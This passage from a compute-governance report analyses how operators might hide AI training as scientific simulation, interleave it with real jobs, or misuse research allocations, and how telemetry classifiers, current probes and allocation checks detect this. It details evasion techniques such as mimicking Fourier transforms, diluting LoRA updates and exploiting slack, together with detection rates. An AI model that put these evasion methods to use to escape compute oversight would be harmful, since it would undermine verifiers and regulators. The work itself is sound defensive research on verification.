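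Their classifier uses two random forests in sequence. The first separates machine learning from other work, and the second distinguishes training from inference within the machine learning work. The first uses all the statistics, including the absolute levels of power and memory use, because these levels differ considerably between ordinary AI and non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari removed the levels from the second so that an evader could not pass simply by imitating those typical of inference.

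The first stage matters most when training is disguised as scientific simulation, because training that passes as non-AI work there never reaches the second stage, and the safeguard against imitated levels does not apply.

The classifier was correct 98.2% of the time on runs it had not been trained on, and its overall false-alarm rate was 3.06%. The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate for scientific runs, which made up about 12% of the permitted runs. If every run counted equally, that rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the false alarms were scientific runs, to about a quarter, if all of them were.

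Simple thresholds would not have been enough. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 configurations that did no training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. All 286 ran AI models, so the test doesn't show how often simulations would fall within that range, but the overlap explains why the classifier relies so much on how the signals change over time.

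The researchers then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier on the results. One of the 20 resulting families of disguise made training resemble non-AI work by imitating either a Fourier transform or cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained without any disguised examples caught this family only 18–27% of the time. When it was trained on the other families, it caught 99.1%, and when the examples included this family as well, it caught 100%.

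That 99.1% favours the verifier, and it is the closest published measurement to a detection rate for training disguised as scientific simulation, since weather and chemistry codes use Fourier transforms. The large improvement suggests that the classifier had learned something about training that survives a disguise. But it may also have learned one team's habits. The same researchers wrote all 20 families with the same AI programming toolkit, PyTorch, so even a held-out family had a good deal in common with the others. They did not test an evader who writes custom low-level code for the chip. Their catalogue of disguises also doesn't report slowdowns, so we don't know how much imitating a Fourier transform would slow training.

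Averaged over the families, the held-out detection rate was 95.2% for evaders without inside knowledge and 92.2% with informed evaders included. Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, but that figure is the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection of runs. The 95.2% and 92.2% averages count every family equally, whereas a real evader would choose the one that worked best. The lowest held-out detection rate was 43%, for an evader who knew how the detector worked.

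On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also compared the card's power readings with those from a meter at the wall socket. Ordinary AI and scientific work drew 68–80 watts more at the wall than the card reported. Several disguises drew 180–230 watts more because they kept the computer's main processor busy. None of those disguises imitated science, but the comparison illustrates how a second measurement can expose a disguise designed to evade the first. The wall meter also partly addresses the study's underlying assumption that the operator cannot forge the card's readings.

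### How far these tests are from real science

Rahman and Tajdari's collection includes Fourier transforms and many-body simulations, which are good examples of the calculations inside scientific software, but a climate model combines many such routines. It might calculate winds for several steps, then radiation, then write results to disk. None of the 65 runs used a full climate or chemistry code.

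The experiments were also short and small. The 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each, whereas a research simulation can run for days. No experiment used more than one machine, and the largest machines had eight cards. When training ran on several cards, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training it had not seen before, but those disguises were meant to look like inference. The data include no traffic between machines, where training and simulation probably differ most.

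A classifier can fail badly on permitted work that was missing from its examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same model of GPU. The version whose examples included disguised training flagged every recording of a language model reading its prompts, which is a permitted activity. The version without those examples flagged only 2.4% of these recordings, but it completely missed one of the three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference. The verifier could not have told from either classifier which outcome to expect. These tests used AI workloads, but a classifier could plausibly fail in the same way on an unfamiliar ocean model.

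### What mimicry would have to reproduce

If an operator declares a particular simulation, hidden training has to resemble that simulation, not just look unlike training, and some simulation codes behave very differently from a neural network. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured LAMMPS, a popular molecular dynamics code, and the training of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on Nvidia V100 cards. LAMMPS used the card's memory connection 42 times as much as ResNet did, while ResNet used the arithmetic units 4.3 times as much as LAMMPS did. The median power draw of the LAMMPS jobs was at most 180 watts, while a program that only multiplied matrices often reached the card's power limit.

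These figures suggest that training would run at roughly a quarter of its normal speed if it had to keep its arithmetic down to the level of this simulation, not counting any memory traffic added to complete the resemblance. The estimate comes from one network and one setup on an old card, so it should not be applied to simulations in general. LAMMPS itself is limited by arithmetic rather than memory when it simulates the same kind of chemistry at a large scale on several cards. A verifier therefore has to know the input and the size of the job as well as the name of the code.

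The match would also have to hold for every measurement that the verifier takes:

| What the verifier measures | What disguised training would have to match | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Power and memory use | The balance of arithmetic and memory traffic for the declared code and input | Rahman and Tajdari: imitation of a Fourier transform or mining, on single machines |
| Rhythm | The length and depth of the simulation's own cycle | Kimpson and colleagues: simulated power, with inference as the declared workload |
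| Slow changes | Start-up, changes of phase and the writing of results over hours or days | None in these studies |
| Traffic between machines | Exchanges mostly between neighbours, with few sums over the whole machine | None in these studies |
| Type of arithmetic | The declared code's mix of 64-bit and shorter numbers | None in these studies |

The last three rows probably favour the verifier. To imitate a 64-bit climate code in these respects, an operator would have to give up frequent gradient averaging and fast 16-bit arithmetic, which would make the hardware much less useful for training. A chemistry code that mostly multiplies large matrices would be harder for the verifier. The nine signals do not reveal the type of arithmetic, but Rahman and Tajdari note that data-centre cards have other counters that measure how active their matrix units are.

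No published test settles whether training disguised as a simulation can be detected, because none has included both real scientific codes and an evader imitating them. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads were single routines and an idle card, and their disguises imitated inference. Copos and Peisert used programs closer to real science, but nobody in their experiment tried to disguise a workload.

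Some of the missing data already exists. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) analyses 32,322 jobs that ran VASP, a quantum chemistry code, on the American supercomputer Perlmutter in March 2025. VASP relies heavily on Fourier transforms and linear algebra, and it accounted for at least a fifth of all GPU jobs submitted to the machine that month. Records like these could be used to estimate how often a detector would falsely flag chemistry jobs based on their power and memory use. But the readings were taken only once every ten seconds, which is too infrequent to follow a cadence of about a second. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used readings taken ten times as often.

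A better test would record several full codes at one reading a second or faster, using the range of inputs that scientists use. The researchers would leave whole codes out of the detector's examples and report the false-alarm rate for each code left out. A separate team without access to the detector would then try to make training resemble one of the codes, and would measure both the slowdown and the detection rate. A slowdown would give the verifier more time to notice the training run. At a quarter of normal speed, a one-month run would take four months.

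## Training mixed with real simulation

An operator can avoid the difficulties of mimicry by interleaving, which means running a real simulation and training in the time or on the chips that the simulation leaves free. The declared code produces valid results, so evidence of training has to come from computing time that the simulation did not need.

Finding simulation and AI training on the same machine is not suspicious in itself. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026), a guide for scientists who use supercomputers, describes projects that combine simulation, training and inference. In protein design, for example, molecular dynamics can run on CPUs, and a generative model can train on GPUs whenever a batch of results is ready.

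### Sharing the hardware

Interleaving can take place over time, across chips or inside a single chip.

An operator can interleave the two over time, using the whole machine for simulation for some hours and then for training for some hours. Long simulations regularly save their state in case of a fault, so pausing them is routine. But any sensor reading taken during the training hours will show ordinary training, so this works only if the verifier checks rarely or uses a poor detector.

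An operator who interleaves across chips might run the simulation on 9,000 chips and the training on 1,000, so that neither program interrupts the other. Supercomputer centres have openly done something similar. Their schedulers leave some machines empty while a large job waits for enough of them to become free, and *MalleTrain* (Ma and Foster, 2024) reports that up to 10% of machines are idle for this reason. The MalleTrain system uses them to train neural networks. An earlier system, *BFTrainer* (2021), gives the machines back as soon as another job needs them, so the training doesn't affect other jobs. Training can therefore run on machines that are only briefly free, at least for the modest networks these systems were designed for.

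Two programs can also share one chip. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this on Nvidia cards. With time-slicing, the chip switches rapidly between programs and does no useful work during each switch. With Multi-Process Service (MPS), the programs run at the same time on different parts of the chip but share its memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the computing units and the memory into fixed slices, but a busy program in one slice can still push the card to its power limit and slow the programs in the others. Hidden training in one slice could therefore slow the declared simulation in another.

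How much the programs slow each other depends on how much of the chip each one needs. *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications* (2025) tested small training jobs from particle physics on an A100. With time-slicing, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of jobs on the card. It hardly grew with MPS, because each job alone left most of the chip unused. Hidden training could share a chip in the same way with a simulation that uses little of it, though the benchmark did not include a simulation.

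### Slack

Slack is the gap between the computing time claimed for a simulation and the time it needs:

slack = claimed chip-hours − needed chip-hours

Suppose an ocean simulation needs 90 days on 1,000 chips and the operator declares that it takes 100. The extra ten days give the operator 240,000 chip-hours that could be used for training. The simulation's output proves that it ran but not that it needed all 100 days, because the same code with the same input gives essentially the same currents and temperatures whether it runs quickly or slowly.

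Honest users also leave much of their GPU time unused, which makes it hard to recognise when dishonest users do the same. According to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025), about three-quarters of jobs on the American supercomputer Polaris keep their GPUs busy for half of their running time or less. Each job has sole use of all four GPUs in every machine assigned to it, so nobody else can use the idle time. *Enhancing Performance Insight at Scale* (2026) found that a single run of GAMESS, a chemistry code, divided its work unevenly and left several GPUs idle for long periods while others caught up.

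A simulation can also keep a chip busy while leaving most of its memory free. In the records of VASP jobs on Perlmutter, *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* found that at least 90% of jobs reached a GPU utilisation above 82%, but only the top 5% used more than about a third of the card's memory. Training needs memory for its weights, gradients and optimizer data, so a verifier could notice training hidden on such a card from unusually high memory use. This works only if the verifier can trust the memory reading and knows how much memory the declared input should take.

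To estimate slack, the verifier needs to know how fast the simulation could have run. For AI workloads, Baker and colleagues suggest the cautious assumption that the operator ran the declared work efficiently, so that the verifier counts only the chip-hours an efficient run would need.

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

Any computing time beyond what the verifier estimates the declared simulation needs counts as unexplained. That estimate depends on how efficiently the code can use the chip. For training, the best achievable utilisation is fairly well known, since developers commonly reach around 50%. Simulation codes vary much more, and many spend most of their time waiting for memory. If the verifier believes that a code can reach at most 5% of the chip's peak and the operator's engineers get it to 6%, the simulation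 needs only five-sixths of the time allowed for it. The one-point error leaves about 17% of the allowed time free for undeclared training. If the estimate is too high, an honest centre can't account for hours that it really used.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure hardware around AI chips, suggests that an operator could add up signed receipts for all its simulations to show that its chips did no AI work that month. The result depends on whether the receipts measure hours or operations. A slow simulation can account for every hour in the month, but if the receipts measure operations, an honest simulation that reaches 5% of peak leaves 95% of the chip's capacity unexplained.

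An operator can also inflate the amount of work rather than the time it takes. Baker and colleagues discuss declarations that count the same job more than once, code that contains unnecessary calculations, and results that could have been predicted with less computing. They propose checks for each and consider unnecessary calculations the hardest to rule out. They were writing about AI workloads, but similar methods could work in scientific computing. For instance, climate researchers often run one model dozens of times from slightly different starting states, and a verifier would have to confirm that each run was a separate calculation.

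Power readings limit slack only loosely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much hidden arithmetic could fit within both the time and the energy that the declared work leaves unexplained. The limit on time is

hidden operations ÷ machine's capacity ≤ (1 − h) × γ

Here capacity is the number of operations the machine could do in the declared number format, h is the fraction of that capacity the declared work uses, and γ is how many times faster the hidden work's format runs. Schieffer and colleagues list an H100's peak as 60 trillion operations per second for 32-bit numbers and 1,000 trillion for 16-bit numbers, which makes γ about 17. A 32-bit simulation that uses 90% of the machine's capacity therefore leaves room for about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations as the machine's full 32-bit capacity.

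Measuring energy narrows the limit on hidden work less than one might expect, because the energy an operation uses depends on the values it processes. On an A100, 16-bit operations use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each. A verifier who had only a power meter and had confirmed the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in that format, or 0.66 times if the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, as most training does. These are theoretical upper limits, but in tests the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of a machine's capacity in runs that used the same energy as runs with no hidden work. Rerunning the declared work and making several further assumptions reduced the limit to 0.059. The declared work in these measurements was matrix multiplication, so the figures would differ for a simulation limited by memory.

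### How much training fits in a hidden share

Consider the cluster of 10,000 chips from the first section, which could reach 10^25 operations in 29 days if it did nothing but train. If hidden training gets a share s of the machine and runs at a fraction e of its normal efficiency, the time it needs is

days = 29 ÷ (s × e)

With a 10% share of the machine at half efficiency, the training takes about 579 days. Half efficiency is a reasonable assumption for training that has to stop and start or run on scattered chips. The table keeps efficiency fixed and varies the share. It also shows how much longer the simulation takes when it loses that share, a delay the operator would have to explain.

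| Hidden share | Extra time for the simulation | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10% | 11% | 58 days | 579 days | 16 years |
| 25% | 33% | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 50% | 100% | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |

Someone who takes only a small share of this cluster therefore can't practically reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations. Reaching the European threshold within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist expect developers to accept requires a share above about 10%. A 10% share would break the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 operations in only two months.

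Giving training a very small share of the computing power is hard to detect but achieves little. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so a verifier could hardly notice a simulation running 1% slow. At that share, though, the training would take almost 16 years to reach 10^25. A 50% share is fast, but the operator has to claim that the simulation runs at half its real speed, and anyone who has used the same code elsewhere could dispute that. Shares between about 5% and 25% are difficult for a verifier because the loss of speed could pass for poor tuning. A verifier could measure that loss directly by timing a rerun of part of the simulation.

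A small share of a larger cluster provides more compute for hidden training. With 100,000 chips, a 5% share at half efficiency would reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days. The verifier therefore has to set the allowed slack in chip-hours rather than as a percentage.

Such a run also leaves traces other than slack. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the facility detector caught every run even when training made up only a fifth of the computing load. They did not test smaller shares, or a main load with a strong rhythm of its own, which a large simulation might have.

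### A current probe on one chip

The most detailed experiment on mixed workloads is by Gargiulo and Kulp, who measured one H200 card with a current probe. They recorded 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, running inference and three types of training: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning that adds up gradients from several batches before each update, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded each model on each task, and each non-AI workload, ten times, which produced 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each.

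They calculated 30 statistics from each trace, mostly about how the current's fluctuations were distributed across frequencies, and left out the absolute level of the current. Their classifier had the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one reading in 256, so the probe does not have to be so fast.

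Training was easiest to recognise by its optimizer update. The chip spends most of this phase moving weights to and from memory, so it briefly draws less current than during the forward and backward passes. Inference does not produce this dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. Three of the disguises mixed training with real inference, and the fourth slowed training down. The table gives the loss of training speed for four of the models, and the share of disguised traces that the classifier detected.

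| Class of concealment | Loss of training speed | Detected with no disguises in the examples | Detected in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update into pieces | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Diluting training with decoy inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluting LoRA with decoy inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Diluted LoRA was hardest to detect because its update took up only about 1% of each recording, too little to shift statistics calculated over all five seconds. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest held-out detection rate, 43%, was also for diluted LoRA. To catch it, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that searches each trace for one deep, short dip with mostly low frequencies, which raised held-out detection to between 98% and 100%. They set the rule to cause no new false alarms in their own ordinary recordings,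 but it caused some in recordings they had not used to set it.

Diluted LoRA can adapt an existing model, but it changes too few weights to train a large new one well. A developer who wanted to train a new model with more than 10^25 operations would probably have to use one of the classes that the probe detected at least 99% of the time.

These rates are all for training hidden in inference, and the non-AI workloads were mostly single routines, so the results do not predict how the probe would perform at a climate centre. Comparing recordings with a reference for the declared work may transfer better to simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports that this method detected all 188 bursts of training alternated with inference, but that test did not include simulation either.

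### Does a simulation hide the update better than inference does?

Nobody has tested this directly, so the answer has to come from what each program does on the chip.

A simulation may hide the update itself better. The added rule works because the forward and backward passes draw a fairly steady current, and the update shows up as a dip. Many simulations also produce dips, when chips wait for boundary values from their neighbours, write results to disk or run a routine limited by memory. LAMMPS, which uses the memory connection heavily, might spend much of its time in a state that resembles an update. A verifier would then have to either accept more false alarms or require a deeper dip before raising an alarm, and so miss more training.

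The rest of the training step is probably easier to find. Declared inference can hide training's forward passes because it also consists of forward passes through a similar model, but most simulations contain nothing like them. Schieffer and colleagues recorded which arithmetic units several programs used on an H100. LAMMPS used only the 64-bit units, and NekRS, a code for fluid flow, used the 64-bit and 32-bit ones. Training a small language model used the 16-bit matrix units, which neither simulation used. Activity in those units during a declared LAMMPS run would need an explanation. However, this evidence comes from counters on the chip, which can be forged like other telemetry.

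Forward and backward passes take up most of the time in ordinary training, so a 64-bit simulation is probably worse cover than inference when training shares the chip with the cover program and the verifier can trust the counters. If the verifier has only a current probe, either could be the better cover. A fairly small experiment could test this by recording several full simulation codes, first alone and then with training on the same card, and comparing the detection rates with those for inference.

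If the training and the simulation run on separate chips, the simulation does not hide the update from a probe on a training chip. It helps only against a meter that sums readings across many chips, or a verifier who probes only a few chips.

### Repeated observation

A hidden run that lasts for months gives the verifier many chances to detect it. If each observation has a probability p of catching the training, and the observations are independent, the probability of catching it at least once in n observations is

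P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A verifier with a 5% chance of detecting the training in each five-minute window has a 46% chance of detecting it within an hour and is almost certain to detect it within a day.

A smaller share does not necessarily reduce this exposure. At half efficiency, 10^25 operations take about 58 days of the whole cluster's time, or nearly 17,000 five-minute windows. An operator who interleaves over time needs the same number of training windows whether they fill two months or are spread over two years. A smaller share does help the operator if the verifier checks only occasionally. If training runs 10% of the time and a check detects it 90% of the time when it is running, one randomly timed check has a 9% chance of catching it, and 30 checks have a 94% chance of catching it at least once. The checks have to be unpredictable, since an operator who knew the schedule could pause the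 training.

The formula overstates detection when the observations are correlated. Suppose a detector catches 27% of windows on average. If every run has the same 27% chance in each window, the verifier will soon catch them all. But if the detector always catches 27% of runs and never catches the others, it will still have caught only 27% after a year. Real cases lie between these extremes, and the correct calculation takes the average over runs:

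P = average over runs r of [1 − (1 − p_r)^n]

Here p_r is the chance of detecting run r in one window. This average is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the average p.

Kimpson and colleagues' most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows, so the simple formula predicts 98% detection within an hour. In their simulations, the verifier caught only 44% of runs within an hour and 75% within six hours. Part of the gap arises because their test requires stronger evidence than a single alarm. The rest is because each run kept its own cadence all day, and at some cadences the disguise worked in nearly every window. In 15 of the 200 runs, the detector flagged at most 2% of windows, close to its 1% false-alarm rate for permitted work.

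False alarms accumulate in the same way, which is why Kimpson and colleagues combine a day's windows into one test. The test keeps a running score that starts at 1:

1. Compare each window's detector reading with 5,000 windows from simulated facilities without the large training run, and find the proportion q that scored at least as high.
2. Multiply the running score by 1 ÷ (2√q). An ordinary window lowers the score, while one that only 1% of permitted windows would match multiplies it by 5.
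3. Raise an alarm when the score passes 1,000.

For a facility without the hidden run, the score has at most a 0.1% chance of ever passing 1,000, however long the verifier watches. This guarantee assumes false alarms in different windows are independent. That assumption could easily fail at a scientific computing centre, because a simulation may repeat the same loop for weeks. If its rhythm resembles training in one window, it will probably do so in the next thousand, and the score will climb until the verifier wrongly accuses the centre.

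Kimpson and colleagues suggest a remedy from gravitational-wave astronomy, where researchers list the frequencies their instruments are known to produce and discard signals that match. A verifier could keep a similar list for each facility. Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knows the list could shift the training to a listed frequency. An operator who runs a real simulation with a strong rhythm would already have such a frequency available.

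## Training run on research computing allocations

A tenant who misuses a research allocation may not need mimicry or interleaving, because a committee has already approved the stated project. How useful that approval is as cover depends on what the computing centres check and how much training one award can support.

### How three programmes grant and supervise time

The largest American awards come from INCITE, a US Department of Energy programme. It allocates up to 60% of the time on two of the country's fastest open science machines, Frontier at the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) and Aurora at Argonne, according to OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). INCITE counts time in node-hours, where a node is one computer in the cluster, with several accelerators.

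INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* call for a narrative of up to 15 pages and a table giving the node-hours, software and dates for each milestone. Applicants must also supply performance measurements from the code they intend to run, not a related one. Outside scientists then judge the proposal's merit, and the computing centres judge whether the team can use the machine well. Awards last one to three years. For multi-year projects, INCITE checks each year whether the team met its milestones and whether the scope has changed.

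To invent a climate project, a tenant would therefore need a climate code that already runs well on a very large machine and a team with a track record in the field. A real climate group that diverts part of its award to AI training seems a more likely offender.

Once the work starts, OLCF restricts users to the scope of the approved project. Users have no expectation of privacy, and staff with administrator rights can read any file and log in as any user. Penalties for misuse include closed accounts, loss of the allocation and legal action. Each project's principal investigator must also report progress every quarter. If a report is a month late, OLCF suspends the project's jobs, and after three months it locks out all the project's users. ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting* sets similar penalties for Aurora.

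OLCF also takes back unused time. An INCITE project that has used less than 10% of its award by 1 May can lose up to 30% of what remains, and one still below 10% on 1 September can lose up to 75%. This makes it harder to save a large balance for training late in the year. It also gives honest teams a reason to use their hours quickly, so a burst of activity before either date is weak evidence of misuse.

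The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, buys supercomputers that national centres operate. Under its *Call for Proposals for Regular Access Mode* (2025), a committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals, and successful projects get access for one year. The principal investigator must send a final report within three months of the project's end. If the report never arrives, EuroHPC may reject future proposals from anyone in the research group, according to *EuroHPC Access*, a guide from the Slovenian centre HPC Vega. The Italian centre CINECA (2024) ends a user's right to use its machines when the original purpose is no longer valid.

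The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates, requires much less. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proposal must be under three pages, at least two reviewers read it, and the applicant gets an answer within three months. Review takes two weeks for a small start-up project. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, projects then report in a few paragraphs after one month and again after six, and in three pages at the end. But every NAIRR project must include AI, so a tenant has no reason to pass off training as simulation, and a dishonest one would instead lie about which model the project was training.

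A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes, keeps accounting logs that typically show who used how many nodes and for how long. These logs can expose an unfamiliar user or a project that exceeded its allocation, but they don't show what a program was calculating. ACCESS, NSF's programme for sharing research computers, requires the logs from NSF-funded machines that allocate their own time, along with the names and organisations of users and the number of GPUs in the machine. The project's name and field of science are only "desirable".

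The reports may also come too late to stop a run. An award of two million node-hours would last about 44 days on a fifth of Frontier, which has more than 9,400 nodes. INCITE projects start in January and file their first quarterly report on 1 April. Even allowing for time in the queue, a tenant might have used most of the award by then. The threat of losing the next award should deter a group that depends on these machines, but the centre has to examine jobs while they are running to interrupt a training run.

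### What an award could buy

For an award, the formula for counting operations becomes

operations = node-hours × chips per node × peak speed × utilisation × 3,600

INCITE expects to award between 500,000 and two million node-hours on each machine, though some projects may get more. A Frontier node has four AMD MI250X accelerators, each with a peak of about 3.83 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, an award of two million node-hours gives

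2,000,000 × 4 × 3.83 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 operations

The table compares this with other awards and with whole machines. The figure for the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5 is the largest request that EuroHPC accepts for the machine's GPU section, as reproduced by the grant-listing website Granted AI. Vista, in Texas, has 608 H100-class chips, the most of any federally supported machine that Dahan and colleagues list for NAIRR.

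| Computing time | Amount | Operations at 40% utilisation | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small INCITE award on Frontier | 500,000 node-hours | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Large INCITE award on Frontier | 2 million node-hours | 4.4 × 10^24 | 44% |
| Large INCITE award on Aurora | 2 million node-hours | 1.4 × 10^25 | 140% |
| Largest request on MareNostrum 5 | 4.6 million GPU-hours | 6.7 × 10^24 | 67% |
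| All of Vista for a year | 5.3 million GPU-hours | 7.7 × 10^24 | 77% |
| All of Frontier for a year | 82 million node-hours | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1,800% |

On Frontier, a tenant would need more than two large awards to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, or one large award renewed at the same size into a third year. A single large award on Aurora might be enough. Each Aurora node has six Intel accelerators, each with a nominal 16-bit peak of about 8.3 × 10^14 operations a second. But programs often run well below the nominal peak, and at less than about 28% utilisation the Aurora award would also fall short of the threshold.

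An ordinary tenant could not reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Doing so would take about 23 large awards on Frontier, or the whole machine for six and a half months, which is more than 90% of the time INCITE can allocate on Frontier in a year.

Awards matter much more under the draft treaty. Breaking its ban at 10^24 operations would take about 450,000 node-hours on Frontier, which even a small INCITE award would cover. Reaching the monitoring threshold of 10^22 would take only about 4,500 node-hours, less than 1% of a small award. A research group could use that much without noticeably delaying its real work.

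A tenant could also pool several awards, which would be a form of compute structuring. INCITE lets one proposal request time on both Frontier and Aurora, and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on what a project may request. But the five machines with H100-class chips on Dahan and colleagues' list have 1,360 of those chips in total, and a tenant would need all of them for about seven months to reach 10^25 operations. Each extra award also brings another review and usually more colleagues who would have to keep the secret.

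### Mining cryptocurrency on scientific computers

People have misused research computers to mine cryptocurrency. The closest parallel to a dishonest award holder is a case that NSF's inspector general made public in 2014. A researcher used more than $150,000 worth of NSF-funded supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said the jobs were tests. Both universities found the work unauthorised and cut off the researcher's access, and the government suspended the researcher from federal funding.

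Insiders with technical access have done the same. In early 2018 an IT contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used its supercomputers to mine about A$9,400 worth of cryptocurrency, which cost the agency about A$76,000 in computing time. The contractor pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 months, to be served in the community. In the same year, engineers at the Russian nuclear weapons centre in Sarov tried to mine cryptocurrency on a supercomputer that was supposed to stay offline. Security staff noticed when the engineers connected it to the internet. A court later fined one of the engineers.

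Outsiders have also broken into academic supercomputers. In May 2020, several European centres, including the one that ran Britain's ARCHER, shut out their users after intruders logged in with stolen credentials. On some academic systems attacked around that time, intruders installed cryptocurrency mining software, and at one site they ran it only at night to avoid notice, which is a simple form of interleaving over time.

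These cases show that approved users and trusted staff sometimes abuse their access, even for small gains. They all involved cryptocurrency, so they can't be used to estimate how often anyone has hidden AI training under a science award. Hidden training might be harder to notice than mining, because many scientists have good reasons to run AI software on research machines, whereas mining programs have no place there. Miners also need to stay in contact with a network outside the centre, while someone training a model can wait until the end to copy the weights out.

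### Judging whether a job is legitimate

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Safeguarding the Nation's Supercomputers* (2020) describes a detector the lab built for US government supercomputers, partly because of the threat of cryptocurrency mining. The detector uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a series of measurements in order, such as how much data moves from the main processor to the GPU and how much power the GPU's memory draws. The researchers had no large collection of real attacks to learn from, so they assembled one from public code for activities such as mining and password cracking. The system separated authorised from unauthorised work with more than 95% accuracy.

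Unlike most of the tests described so far, this one comes from a scientific setting, but the misuse was not AI training, so it gives no detection rate for a training run under a science award. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of honest jobs, staff at a centre with 1,000 jobs a day would have to investigate about 50 false alarms daily. A user with an unfamiliar mining program might also escape detection more often than the 95% accuracy figure suggests, because PNNL doesn't report a held-out test.

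The larger problem for detecting hidden training is that the system learns which programs belong on a scientific computer, and AI training now belongs on most of them. A centre needs to know whether a job belongs to the project whose allocation it uses. Kevin Barker, one of the PNNL researchers, describes the gap that such tools should fill: once a user has approval, "we kind of trust them to know what they're doing".

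Centres already hold much of the information they would need to close that gap. An INCITE application names the software for each milestone, and staff can see which programs and libraries a job loads. If a project with an award for ocean modelling starts jobs that load the AI toolkit PyTorch, staff can ask why. This check would take little effort and should catch a tenant who trains in the ordinary way under a false label. It would also flag honest groups that have started using neural networks in their simulations, and a tenant could evade it by renaming or rewriting the software.

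I would be easy to measure how often the check raises false alarms.

A centre could take a year of past jobs, compare the software each one loaded with the software named in its award, and ask the teams about mismatches. To measure the detection rate, it could have a few volunteers run small training jobs under simulation awards without telling the staff who do the checking.

Research centres are better placed than commercial clouds to detect disguised training. Heim and colleagues expect that a cloud provider could recognise large-scale training and count its operations from billing records and basic technical data. But they say a provider cannot currently verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. OLCF staff have that access under rules every user accepts.

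Direct access matters because storage limits alone wouldn't reveal a large run, but staff who opened the files would find text instead of the ocean temperatures they expected. By a common rule of thumb, 4.4 × 10^24 operations would suit a model with about 190 billion weights and 15 terabytes of training text. One saved copy of the weights and optimizer data would take about three more terabytes. OLCF gives each project a shared working area of 50 terabytes, so all this would fit without a special request.

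### Applying for AI time openly

A tenant has little reason to lie about a small training run. INCITE, for example, invites "Artificial Intelligence (AI) campaigns" alongside simulation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* reports an award of 200,000 node-hours on Frontier to develop language models for public health surveillance. Using the full award for training at 40% utilisation would allow about 4.4 × 10^23 operations.

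Europe also openly awards research computing time for AI work. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers six-month awards for scientific work with AI, explicitly including large language models. This type of award can take up to a quarter of EuroHPC's share of machine time, according to ADR Association (2025), a European AI and robotics association. A separate competition that EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February offers one AI project up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year.

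A company that wants to keep its model secret still has a motive to hide its training run, because NAIRR projects must make their results public and free access to EuroHPC machines is for open research. INCITE accepts proprietary work, but the company must pay the full cost and go through the same review. Someone whose run would break a ban also has a motive to hide it.

When a computing award is openly for AI work, a dishonest tenant has to hide which model it is training, but not the fact that it is training one. A project with permission to train a small weather model, for example, can load PyTorch, use 16-bit arithmetic and save weights without attracting attention. To find out that it was training a large language model instead, the centre would have to check the model's size and the number of operations against the award.

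### When the centre takes part

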